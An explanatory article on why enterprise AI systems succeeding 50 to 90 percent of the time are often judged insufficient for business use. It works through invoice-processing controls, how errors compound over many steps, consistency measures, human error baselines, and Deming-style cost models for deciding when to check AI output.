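# Reliability thresholds for enterprise AI: why success 50 to 90 percent of the time is often judged insufficient for business use

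## What "reliable enough for business use" means

A reliability threshold is the level of performance an organisation requires of an AI system before letting it do part of its work. These thresholds became a practical concern when companies began using language models, and agents built on them, for jobs such as reading contracts, answering customers and posting transactions. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, for example to search a database, fill in a form or send a payment. Language models and agents do much of this work well but get some of it wrong. A system's success rate is the share of tasks it completes acceptably, and its error rate is the rest. Many researchers and consultants hold that a success rate between 50 and 90 percent is too low for a business process.

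The value of a tool that gets nine jobs in ten right depends mostly on how much work it takes to find the mistakes, how much harm they do if nobody finds them, and whether anyone can tell beforehand which jobs will go wrong.

### Who makes the claim

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried to hand some of its own work to AI models. The two best models met 65% of the items on the checklists Epoch would use to grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes this result under the heading "A 65% score is still a failed task". Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if a colleague had submitted it, and a person still had to find and fix each mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, and none met the employee standard.

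Epoch accepts imperfect reliability for at least one task. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because one model already produced an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch presumably tolerates the failures because people can tell at a glance whether a chart is acceptable.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University, makes the narrower claim that an agent which gets nine tasks in ten right, but whose failures nobody can predict, can be good enough to help a person and still be unacceptable working by itself. A 90% success rate might be fine if the failures were predictable or the system did not act alone. The paper treats reliability as more than the average success rate and borrows four dimensions from fields such as aviation and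 nuclear power: consistency (the same behaviour when the same task runs again), robustness (stable performance when conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches results) and safety (limits on how bad a failure gets).

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a model's capability guarantees its reliability only when its accuracy is perfect. Below that, reliability needs its own measure, because two models with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to recognise, while the other fails on a different set every time.

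The highest threshold comes from *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, which Reeve and Behrens wrote for the consulting firm Oliver Wyman in July 2025. They argue that for most business processes "anything less than 99% reliability means checking every output", which wipes out the efficiency gain. In their own evaluations, leading models of the time reasoned about paragraphs of annual reports with roughly 90% reliability, and closer to 50% when they had to work from the full document. The article gives no details of these tests. The 99% figure is a rule of thumb, and the article gives no derivation for it. It also holds only if failures come without warning, because a company that could tell which outputs were doubtful would check only those.

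Reeve and Behrens limit the rule by separating "trust" tasks, such as credit risk assessment, from "discovery" tasks. In discovery tasks, people generate many ideas and throw most of them away, so a bad idea wastes only a few seconds.

### What paying an invoice involves

Supplier invoices are a good test case because nearly every company pays them and the work is dull. Someone reads the supplier's name, invoice number, line items, total and due date. Someone matches these to a purchase order and to a record that the goods arrived, charges the cost to an account, gets an approval and releases the money. A mid-sized company might do this a thousand times a month, and an auditor may ask about any of those payments a year later.

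Much of the accounting profession bases its idea of a well-run process on the internal control framework published by COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing bodies. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to generative AI, with invoice handling among its examples, and very little of the guidance concerns average accuracy.

Repeatability comes up early. The same invoice, entered twice, should lead to the same posting. A spreadsheet formula behaves this way without effort, but a generative model produces its output probabilistically and can be confidently wrong, so COSO tells companies to treat each output as a claim that needs validating. The setup can shift too, when a vendor updates the model or a colleague edits the prompt. COSO therefore wants prompts and settings under change control, with approvals and retesting. (Not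 every use calls for this. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool with the same ideas every time would be consistent and useless.)

For people outside the company, the same requirement means that like cases are treated equally. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's customer-service agent that approves a refund request on three runs out of five and denies the identical request on the other two. If one customer gets a refund and another in the same position does not, the airline risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. Suppliers also compare how a company treats them.

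For uses with significant impact, COSO asks for logs of prompts, outputs, model versions and settings that are detailed enough for an investigator to reconstruct what happened. Without them, a company may pay an invoice correctly but be unable to show why.

Companies also commit to deadlines, such as payment within thirty days, and a cautious system can make them miss those deadlines. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a wrong currency setting made an AI reconciliation tool incorrectly flag a batch of matches as exceptions. People had to clear the false alarms, and the month-end close slipped by two days. COSO suggests service-level agreements for handling the queue of exceptions.

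Finally, a person has to be responsible for mistakes before the first payment goes out, because nobody can discipline a model. COSO calls for every AI tool to have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for what it does. It also calls for different people to configure the tool and review its output.

A high success rate does not meet any of these requirements on its own. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. For example, a company would have to decide whether charging the right amount to the wrong account counts as a failure, and whether scanned faxes count as normal conditions. In another of COSO's cases, a tool that extracted termination clauses from supplier contracts was highly accurate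 on clean PDFs and much less accurate on scanned faxes, so a single figure would not have described its performance on either.

### Ninety percent of what

Even with those points settled, "90 percent" can describe very different systems. Suppose the company handles 1,000 invoices a month, each with ten fields to fill in.

If the unit is the task, the system handles 900 invoices correctly and gets 100 wrong.

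If success is measured per item, the system fills in 9,000 of 10,000 fields correctly, but the company still doesn't know how many of its 1,000 invoices are correct. The 1,000 wrong fields could all be in the same 100 invoices, leaving 900 without errors, or there could be one in every invoice, leaving none. If errors were independent across fields, about 349 invoices would have no errors (0.9^10 ≈ 0.349). Epoch's 65% is also a per-item figure. The models met 65% of checklist items but delivered no task that Epoch would have accepted as it stood.

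If the 90% success rate applies to each step, then reading, matching, coding and posting an invoice each work nine times in ten. All four steps must succeed for the invoice to be processed correctly, so the share of correct invoices is normally lower than 90%.

Finally, an average can hide the most when it is taken over runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, computing (2*p* − 1)² from its success rate *p*, and averaging the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two systems could each get 90% of 1,000 invoices right and still have different scores. One that fails on the same 100 invoices in every run scores 1, while one that gets each invoice right in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64. The company can find the first system's 100 failures, which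 may all be scans from one supplier, and send those invoices to a clerk. The second system could get any invoice wrong, and running it again might produce a different payment.

### Who checks, and how much

How much an AI system's reliability matters depends on whether a person approves its output before it takes effect. *Assistance* includes this approval step, which *automation* omits. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to this step, since a programmer can reject a bad suggestion before it does harm.

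If the success rate is 90% per invoice, a clerk who checks everything has to open all 1,000 to find the 100 wrong ones, and the company gains only if checking an invoice is quicker than processing it. The clerk also has to verify the AI's work rather than rely on it. COSO contrasts a manager who approves an AI's match by looking only at the AI's output with one who redoes the match on all items or a sample. Only the second has verified anything. Careful inspectors also miss errors. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection in other fields. A clerk who missed errors at that rate would let between 16 and 30 of the 100 wrong invoices through. These are escaped errors, meaning wrong outputs that pass any checking and reach their user.

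In the middle arrangement, a person checks some outputs. COSO's example is a reconciliation agent that posts an entry by itself only when its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies, and sends everything else to a person. How much this helps depends on how well low confidence predicts errors. Suppose the system flags 200 of the 1,000 invoices. If the flags catch 90 of the 100 errors, the clerk checks only a fifth of the invoices and 10 errors go uncaught. If the flags are no better than chance, the 200 invoices contain about 20 errors and about 80 go uncaught, even though the system's success rate is still 90%.

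When nobody checks, all 100 errors reach the supplier or the ledger every month. Rabanser and colleagues call 90% unacceptable in this situation, which is hard to dispute for payments but easier to dispute if the system only sorts invoices into categories for an internal chart. One company can use all three arrangements at once, processing small routine bills without a check, sending doubtful ones to the queue and always sending large ones to a person.

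### How often people get it wrong

People who set a bar at 90% or 99% seldom mention how often human staff clear it. Good figures are scarce, but some exist.

Clinical researchers have counted typing errors for decades because wrong data can spoil a trial. Garza and colleagues searched the medical literature and found 93 papers from 1978 to 2008 that reported errors against the number of data fields inspected. After removing outliers, they pooled the error rates by method. These rates are per field, so the last column below converts each one to the share of ten-field records with at least one error, assuming errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster, which would make the true share lower.

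| Method | Pooled error rate per field | Ten-field records with at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people enter the data separately, a third settles differences | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| One person enters the data | 0.29% | 2.9% |
| Software reads scanned forms | 0.74% | 7% |
| Someone extracts the data from medical records | 6.57% | 49% |

The figures are old, and few of the studies were controlled. Differences in how errors are counted can change a rate by a factor of two or more, and Garza and colleagues suspect that published rates run low because teams with embarrassing ones have less reason to report them. Still, the gap between copying and extracting is too wide for counting rules to explain. The error rate is about 0.3 percent for typing a value from a structured form, but more than 6 percent for finding the right value in a patient's record. In the worst study of extraction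 from patient records, more than a quarter of the fields were wrong.

Error rates can be even higher in casework, which involves more judgment. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays compensation to people disabled in military service. For its *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026), the VA's Office of Inspector General checked a stratified random sample of 229 from about 27,100 proposed benefit cuts that staff had closed in 2024. It estimated that about 34% of the 27,100 cases contained at least one error, and department officials agreed with the findings. Roughly 4,000 of the estimated 9,300 faulty cases led to wrong payments, totaling at least $16.9 million in overpayments and underpayments. Others had errors such as an outdated summary sheet.

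The 34% figure covers only reductions and terminations, which are awkward cases with strict rules about notice, and the auditors counted a case as wrong if it had a single fault of any kind. For claims processing in general, the department reports 94.02% accuracy over twelve months, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. Officials give automation part of the credit, so this figure is not a purely human baseline either.

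By these numbers, the 99% rule looks too lenient for some work and too strict for others. A system that got 99% of fields right would make over three times as many mistakes as a single typist on a structured form. On data extracted from medical records, it would make far fewer mistakes than the people in Garza's studies, and a system that got 95% right would also beat their pooled error rate.

Even with equal error rates, clerks and an AI system would not be interchangeable. Different clerks tend to make different kinds of mistakes, while a misconfigured system makes the same mistake on every document it handles. COSO describes an extraction tool that read discount terms as "no discount" when a new supplier template used unfamiliar wording. The tool would repeat that error on every document in that format until somebody noticed.

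The inspector general's auditors traced many of the errors to gaps in the process, and did not treat the 34% error rate as inevitable in human work. There were no standard system-generated letters, for example, and no way to spot a proposed cut that nobody had finalised. The auditors' recommendations included standardised notices and an automated report to track unfinished cases.

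## How small error rates add up over steps, repeats and volume

Most office work takes several steps, and an error at any one of them can spoil the result. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, errors at different steps are independent, and nobody corrects them along the way, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. For example, if handling an invoice takes four steps and each is done correctly 90% of the time, about 66% of invoices come out right (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66).

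Longer processes fail much more often. A system that gets 80% of steps right completes a five-step task 33% of the time, and one that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step task 36% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
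| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

By the same rule, a company that wants to finish a share *P* of all *n*-step tasks needs each step to succeed with probability *P*^(1/*n*). For 20 steps and a 90% target, that is 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%. When errors are rare, the tolerable error rate per step is roughly the tolerable error rate for the task divided by the number of steps (10% / 20 = 0.5%). If each step met a 99% bar like Reeve and Behrens's, nearly one in five 20-step tasks would still fail.

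### Where the rule goes wrong

Errors in paperwork tend to occur together, so the 36% figure, which assumes they are independent, is probably a bit pessimistic. A faded fax, for example, can make the supplier's name hard to read and the purchase order hard to match. If all the errors of a system with 95% accuracy per step fell on the same 5% of tasks, 95% of tasks would succeed, however many steps they had. If the system never made two errors in the same 20-step task, every task would contain exactly one error and none would succeed. A per-step rate of 95% is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 0% to 95% on 20-step tasks.

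Other departures have the opposite effect. A step can get harder because it is part of a longer task, as Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* with a chain of simple sums. At each step, the model had to multiply the running result by an entry from one list and add an entry from another. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 24-step and 48-step versions of 100 such problems and ran each version eight times. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions. The model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

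For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). A company that measures its per-step success rate on short tasks and multiplies it to predict results on long ones may therefore overestimate how well the system will do. The tests used small models solving arithmetic puzzles without tools, so the size of the effect in office work is unknown.

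Zhao also gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct 24th value, and the failure rate fell back to about that of a short task. Splitting a long job into pieces can therefore help a lot, but someone or something has to check that the value passed from one piece to the next is correct.

### Second tries

The multiplication rule treats every error as fatal, but many are not. Suppose the system notices each failed step and tries it once more, with the same 95% chance of success. The step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Each step's success rate rises to 99.75%, and the 20-step task succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%.

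This large gain from one retry depends on two conditions. The first is that something detects the failure. Software developers have test suites for this, and an invoice total can be checked against the purchase order. A charge to the wrong account is harder to detect because it looks like any other charge. If the system detects only four in five failures, the 20-step task succeeds 79% of the time.

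The other condition is that the second try is independent of the first. A system that reads a British supplier's 03/04 as March 4 instead of April 3 will probably do so on every retry, which adds cost without fixing the error. Such cases seem to be common. METR, a research non-profit, runs AI agents repeatedly on software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Consistent failures need a change of method, such as a different model, better instructions or a person.

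### Five runs in a row

Researchers use two measures to distinguish persistent failures from random ones. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* do. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on tasks such as customer service, introduced pass^k because a programmer can keep the one attempt that passes the tests, while a customer gets only one attempt. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe pass@k as measuring whether retries can rescue a task and pass^k as measuring whether success is reproducible.

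If task *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, then pass^k is the average of *p*ᵢ^k over all tasks. To estimate *p*ᵢ^k, evaluators run each task *n* times and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. A task that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs has 120 possible groups of three runs, of which 56 contain only successes, so its estimated pass^3 is about 47%.

If a system gets 90% of invoices right and always fails on the same tenth, 90% of invoices pass five runs in a row. If it fails at random, only 59% do (0.9^5). For any system with a 90% average, the share is between those two figures.

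Real agents fail partly at random and partly because they consistently struggle with certain tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of operations research problems, an agent that averaged about 40% on the easy tasks solved 18 of 32 at least once in three runs and 7 of 32 every time. If it had had an independent 40% chance of solving each task on each run, those counts would have been about 25 and 2.

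If a system always fails on the same inputs, such as the scans from one supplier, a business can send those to a clerk. It can't pick out random failures in advance. If the company pulls out any 100 of its 1,000 monthly invoices, it removes about 10 errors and leaves about 90 among the other 900. Tests before launch are also less informative when failures are random, because an invoice that passed last week has a one-in-ten chance of failing today.

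Consistent failure helps only if the failing cases share a feature that a person or a rule can spot in advance. A company rarely processes the same invoice twice, so if the system consistently fails on 100 invoices that look like all the others, the company still can't predict which invoices will fail next month.

Random failures can also be exposed by running the job again. If the randomly failing system processes each of the 1,000 invoices twice, both runs will be right on about 810 and both wrong on about 10. The results will differ on the other 180 or so, which a clerk can check. At most about 10 errors get through, instead of 100. The consistent system would give the same wrong answer twice, so the comparison would miss its errors. This method works for outputs that either match exactly or don't, such as ledger postings, but it works much less well for letters to customers and is useless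 if each run actually sends the money.

Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That is sensible for a reactor, but for a system that labels charts, most companies would surely prefer one unpredictable error in 10,000 to one predictable error in ten.

### A hundred errors a day

At the same error rate, a system that handles more transactions produces more errors for people to deal with. A system with a 1% error rate makes, on average, one error every ten days if it handles ten transactions a day, and 100 errors a day if it handles 10,000. *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems a Day* (2026) is an opinion piece on the payments news site PYMNTS by an executive at a company that sells invoicing software. If each error took 20 minutes to sort out, 100 of them would take about 33 hours, or a full working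 day for four clerks.

The average is 100 errors a day whether or not the errors are independent, but independence affects how they are spread over time. If they occur at random, nearly every day has between 80 and 120, and a company can hire enough people to handle them. If they come from a bad template or a changed setting, there may be almost none for weeks and then thousands in one day.

High volume also makes rare errors routine. At a company that handles 10,000 transactions a day, an error that happens once in 10,000 transactions would occur about once a day, which is far too often if the error is paying a fraudster. Safety regulators take volume into account when they set limits. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation authority aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a figure that makes sense only because there are so many flight hours. To keep ordinary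 errors down to one a day, the company would need a 99.99% success rate per transaction, while a firm that reviews two contracts a day would need only 50%.

### O-ring production

Economists had a version of the multiplication rule long before AI agents existed. Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on the O-ring theory of economic development takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, making a product requires several tasks, and the product's value depends on the quality of each task, multiplied together. Imas gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

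Because success rates multiply, one weak task limits the whole process. If five tasks are done right 99% of the time and a sixth 60% of the time, the whole process succeeds 57% of the time, and perfecting the five good tasks would raise that only to 60%. The economist David Autor, quoted in the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), made the reverse point that when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

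*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) complicates the seemingly strong argument that thresholds should be high because a mediocre machine undermines the good work around it. In the paper's model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, which the paper calls the focus mechanism. One of Gans's examples in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, is a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and has more time for difficult diagnoses.

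In a hypothetical example, a worker splits the day between two tasks and gets each right 90% of the time, so both are right 81% of the time. With the whole day for one task, the worker would get it right 98% of the time. A machine doing the other task would then need to succeed only about 83% of the time to match the original result (0.81 / 0.98). At 85%, the machine would be less reliable at that task than the worker was, but the combined result would still improve. The gain disappears if the employer fills the freed time with more work, or if the worker has to spend it checking the machine.

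Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation can come in jumps. Even if machines improve smoothly, a firm may do best to wait and then automate several tasks together. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar conclusion about consecutive steps. A firm may do best to give AI a step that people do better, if AI also handles the steps on either side. One plausible reason is that a person who does only the middle step has to spend time picking up the work, understanding it and passing it back. Consistent with their model, their data on existing automation show that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. A company that sets a threshold for each step separately can therefore reject a chain that would have been worth automating as a whole.

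None of these models suits work where a partial result has value, such as a list of 20 marketing ideas that is still useful if five are bad.

### Half-lives

An agent's work often has no clear steps to count, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used minutes instead. The data came from METR, which had timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured how often AI agents succeeded at them. METR's headline measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

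Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, however far it has got. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of *T* completes a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(*t*/*T*). Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for any success rate *q* is *T* × ln *q* / ln 0.5. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each further nine divides the horizon by roughly ten.

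METR's own figures were already an imperfect fit for a constant failure rate, which predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts it at a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its formula is exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*), where λ sets the overall failure rate and *k* sets how that rate changes during the task. The rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

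For a business, the change makes the outlook for short tasks worse. The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, Weibull with *k* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

METR's standard log-logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

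Zhao argues that these curves should not be read as describing what happens within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten. The failure rate within each task is constant. Across the whole set, 72% of attempts survive the first hour, and 78% of those survive the second. The failure rate seems to fall because attempts at hard tasks tend to fail sooner, leaving a larger share of easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves that the usual curves are compatible even with a failure rate that rises as the agent works. Repeated runs of the same task could settle the matter only if the early steps of a long task were as hard as the same steps in a short one, and in the experiment with sums they were not.

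Measuring task length in human time is also a problem. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so doubling a task's length within that range does not come close to squaring the success rate.

A company that needs 99% reliability therefore cannot extrapolate from a published 50% horizon. It has to test its own task, and higher reliability targets require more testing. If runs are independent, it needs about 300 in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.01%, the level that kept the high-volume company to one error a day, it would need about 30,000.

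## When checking the output costs more than it saves

A person who hands a task to an AI system still has to describe it, check the output and redo the work if the output is wrong. Whether using the system saves time depends on how long these steps take and how often it succeeds.

Let *H* be the time the task takes by hand, *P* the time to instruct the system, *V* the time to check its output, and *p* the success rate per task. If the person spots every wrong output and redoes those tasks from scratch, the average time per task is *P* + *V* + (1 − *p*)*H*. That is less than *H* when

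*p* > (*P* + *V*) / *H*

If people redo failed tasks by hand, the break-even success rate is the time spent handing over a task and checking the output, divided by the time the task takes by hand. For a task that takes 10 minutes by hand and 1 minute to hand over, that rate is 30% if checking takes 2 minutes and 90% if checking takes 8. A system that succeeds 90% of the time saves an average of 6 minutes per task with the shorter check and nothing with the longer one. At a 50% success rate, it saves 2 minutes with the shorter check and adds 4 minutes with the longer one.

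Reeve and Behrens argue that checking every output wipes out the efficiency gain. This holds for work that takes almost as long to check as to do. For example, a partner may have to read the same cases as the writer of a legal memo to find out whether it is sound. The argument doesn't apply to output that people can judge at a glance, such as some charts.

The formula assumes that a wrong output is worthless, which is often untrue. If a person can repair it in *R* minutes, the break-even success rate becomes 1 − (*H* − *P* − *V*)/*R*. With the 8-minute check and 4-minute repairs, the break-even rate falls from 90% to 75%. With the 2-minute check and 4-minute repairs, the system saves time even if every draft is wrong, because instructing, checking and repairing take 7 minutes in total. Repairs can also take longer than starting over, as when a programmer has to untangle someone else's code.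 If a repair takes 15 minutes, the break-even rate with the 2-minute check rises from 30% to 53%.

The person could also ask the system to try again. If tries are independent and each takes *P* + *V* minutes, getting a correct output takes (*P* + *V*)/*p* minutes on average. Above the same break-even rate, this is less than *H*, so retrying is faster than redoing the task by hand. At a 50% success rate with the short check, the task takes 6 minutes on average with retries, compared with 8 if the person redoes failures by hand. Retrying does not help with tasks that the system fails every time.

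If someone checks every output, even a perfect system can speed up the work by at most a factor of *H*/(*P* + *V*), which is 3.3 with the short check and 1.1 with the long one. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same limit to GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional office tasks, and finds that an expert who reviews every GPT-5 output can work at most about 3.6 times as fast.

### Skipping the check

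If nobody checks the output, the system saves 9 minutes on every task, but each error takes someone time to resolve later. The company saves time overall as long as the error rate multiplied by the time needed to resolve an error is below 9 minutes. If an error takes 100 minutes to resolve, the company can tolerate an error rate of up to 9%. If it takes 1,000 minutes, the limit is 0.9%.

These limits assume that the person who would otherwise do the task makes no errors. If that person makes errors at a rate *h*, and those errors cost the same as the system's, the limit is *h* + (*H* − *P*)/*c*, where *c* is the cost of an error. About 2.9% of ten-field records typed by one person contain an error, by Garza and colleagues' figures, which raises the limits to 11.9% and 3.8%. As errors get more expensive, the second term shrinks towards zero and the limit approaches *h*. An unchecked system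 then has to be about as accurate as the person it replaces.

Companies rarely know how much time an error wastes, so Lijo calculates how much it would have to waste to cancel out the time the system saves. This break-even point is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks with an uncaught error. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error wastes less than 600 minutes. A manager who can't say exactly how long a wrong figure in a board memo would take to correct may still know whether it would take more than ten hours.

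All these calculations use averages, which suits a company that makes hundreds of small errors a year but not a company that a single error could bankrupt. They also count everyone's minutes equally, although the person who saves the 9 minutes is often not the one who spends the 100 minutes.

The table compares checking every output with checking none for the 10-minute task, counting only the AI system's errors. The figures are average minutes per task, including time to redo failures or deal with escaped errors.

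| Error rate per task | Check everything, 2 minutes each | Check everything, 8 minutes each | Check nothing, errors cost 100 minutes | Check nothing, errors cost 1,000 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 101.0 |
| 1% | 3.1 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Checking every output saves time once the error rate exceeds *V*/(*c* − *H*). For the 2-minute check, that threshold is 2.2% if a missed error wastes 100 minutes and 0.2% if it wastes 1,000, so at a 1% error rate the check is worthwhile only in the second case.

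### Deming's rule

Manufacturers faced this choice long before AI, when they decided whether to inspect parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the rule that the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave in *Out of the Crisis*. The rule compares the share of parts that are defective with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. If the share is below that ratio, the company should inspect none of the parts, and if it is above, all of them.

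One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective. With 60 circuits in each set, the tests wasted almost $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even error rate was 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

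Deming's rule would give Reeve and Behrens's 99% bar if an escaped error cost a hundred times as much as a check, as it did at the television factory. The rule gives a bar of 99.95% for the department store, and would give 90% if an escaped error cost only ten times as much as a check.

The rule is to inspect either every part or none because it treats every part as equally likely to be bad. If inspecting one part reveals nothing about the others, and inspecting one is worth the cost, then inspecting all of them is too.

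Deming also assumed that a bad part always makes the finished product fail its final test. Invoices have no such test, so a charge to the wrong account may not surface until an audit a year later, if at all. His other important assumption was a steady defect rate, which a company confirms by continuing to inspect a few parts. An AI system's error rate can jump when the vendor updates the model or a supplier changes its invoice template. Baudin (2017), writing about manufacturing, recommends inspecting everything from new or untrusted suppliers until quality improves, which seems sensible for a new AI system too.

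Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. Papadakis, a specialist in inspection technology, reviewed several manufacturing cases and found that practice matched the rule. Even after a long time, though, some of the factories had not improved enough to stop and had to keep inspecting every part indefinitely.

### Why a better model can leave as many errors

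Deming's inspector either tests a part or doesn't, but someone reading a contract or a financial summary can check for one minute or thirty, and will find more errors the longer they look. Lijo models this with a formula from search theory. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an existing error. In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5 minutes, so checking finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten.

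Each additional minute is worth less than the one before, because the draft is more and more likely to be clean. Let *c* be the cost of an escaped error and *R* the cost of repairing an error that the checker finds. The checker should stop when the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error has fallen to

*κ* / (*c* − *R*)

Lijo sets *c* at 600 minutes and *R* at 10, which gives a threshold error rate of 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the system's error rate is below that, checking takes more time than it saves. If it is higher, the best checking time is *κ* × ln(error rate / 0.85%).

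| System's error rate per draft | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

A sensible checker stops when the remaining risk of an error falls to a fixed level, so a better model's drafts take less time to check. Replacing a model that errs 10% of the time with one that errs 1% of the time therefore saves 11.5 minutes per draft but lets the same number of errors through. Fewer errors get through only when the error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point the checker no longer checks the drafts at all.

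When errors are easier to find, checking takes less time and misses fewer of them. If linking every figure to its source cut *κ* from 5 minutes to 1, the best checking time for a model with a 10% error rate would fall from 12.3 minutes to 4.1, and the share of drafts that go out with an error would fall from 0.85% to 0.17%. A company might therefore do better with a model whose answers are easier to verify than with a more accurate one.

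The point at which people stop checking depends on how much of their own time an error would take up. Suppose an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes of the company's time, but only 60 of those minutes are the checker's. The checker's own threshold is then 5/50, or 10%, so it makes sense for them not to check drafts with a 10% error rate.

The flat escape rate depends on Lijo's assumptions, including at most one serious error per draft and a checker who reads for a planned time. If the checker stops at the first error found, Lijo calculates that 0.60% of drafts go out with an error when the model's error rate is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%, so slightly more errors get through with the better model. The escape rate also isn't flat with other search formulas.

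### Over-reliance on the clock

If the system errs in 10% of drafts but the checker believes it errs in 1%, they check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. Including the repairs they no longer make, they save about 12 minutes per draft. But the share of drafts that go out with an error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%, which adds 46 minutes per draft at 600 minutes per error. The company's time sheets show a gain, although it loses about 33.5 minutes per draft overall.

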